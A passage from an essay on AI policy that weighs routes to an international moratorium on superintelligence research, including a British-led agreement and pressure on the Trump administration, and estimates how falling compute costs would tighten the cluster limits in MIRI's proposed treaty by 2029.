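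One approach is to start with other governments. Hunt (2026), a member of the House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the push for a moratorium. He thinks an agreement is possible because even the countries ahead in a military AI race could lose control of their own systems. A British ban could restrict Google DeepMind's work in London, but it could not stop a training run in Texas, and Google could move the work. It is more realistic to hope that other countries will agree on a text and test ways to verify compliance, so that a willing US president could join.

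Another answer is that a worse incident might persuade Trump to support limits that he now rejects. He has said he favours kill switches, and in June 2026 his administration in effect took two Anthropic models off the market, which showed that he can stop a developer and is willing to do so.

Campaigners could also wait for his successor, but waiting makes MIRI's treaty harder to enforce. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, then between the treaty's publication in November 2025 and the next inauguration in January 2029, about 3.2 years, it will fall by a factor of:

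3^3.2 ≈ 34

To keep the same control over what people can train, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to about half of one. Inspectors would then have to watch individual computers as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.
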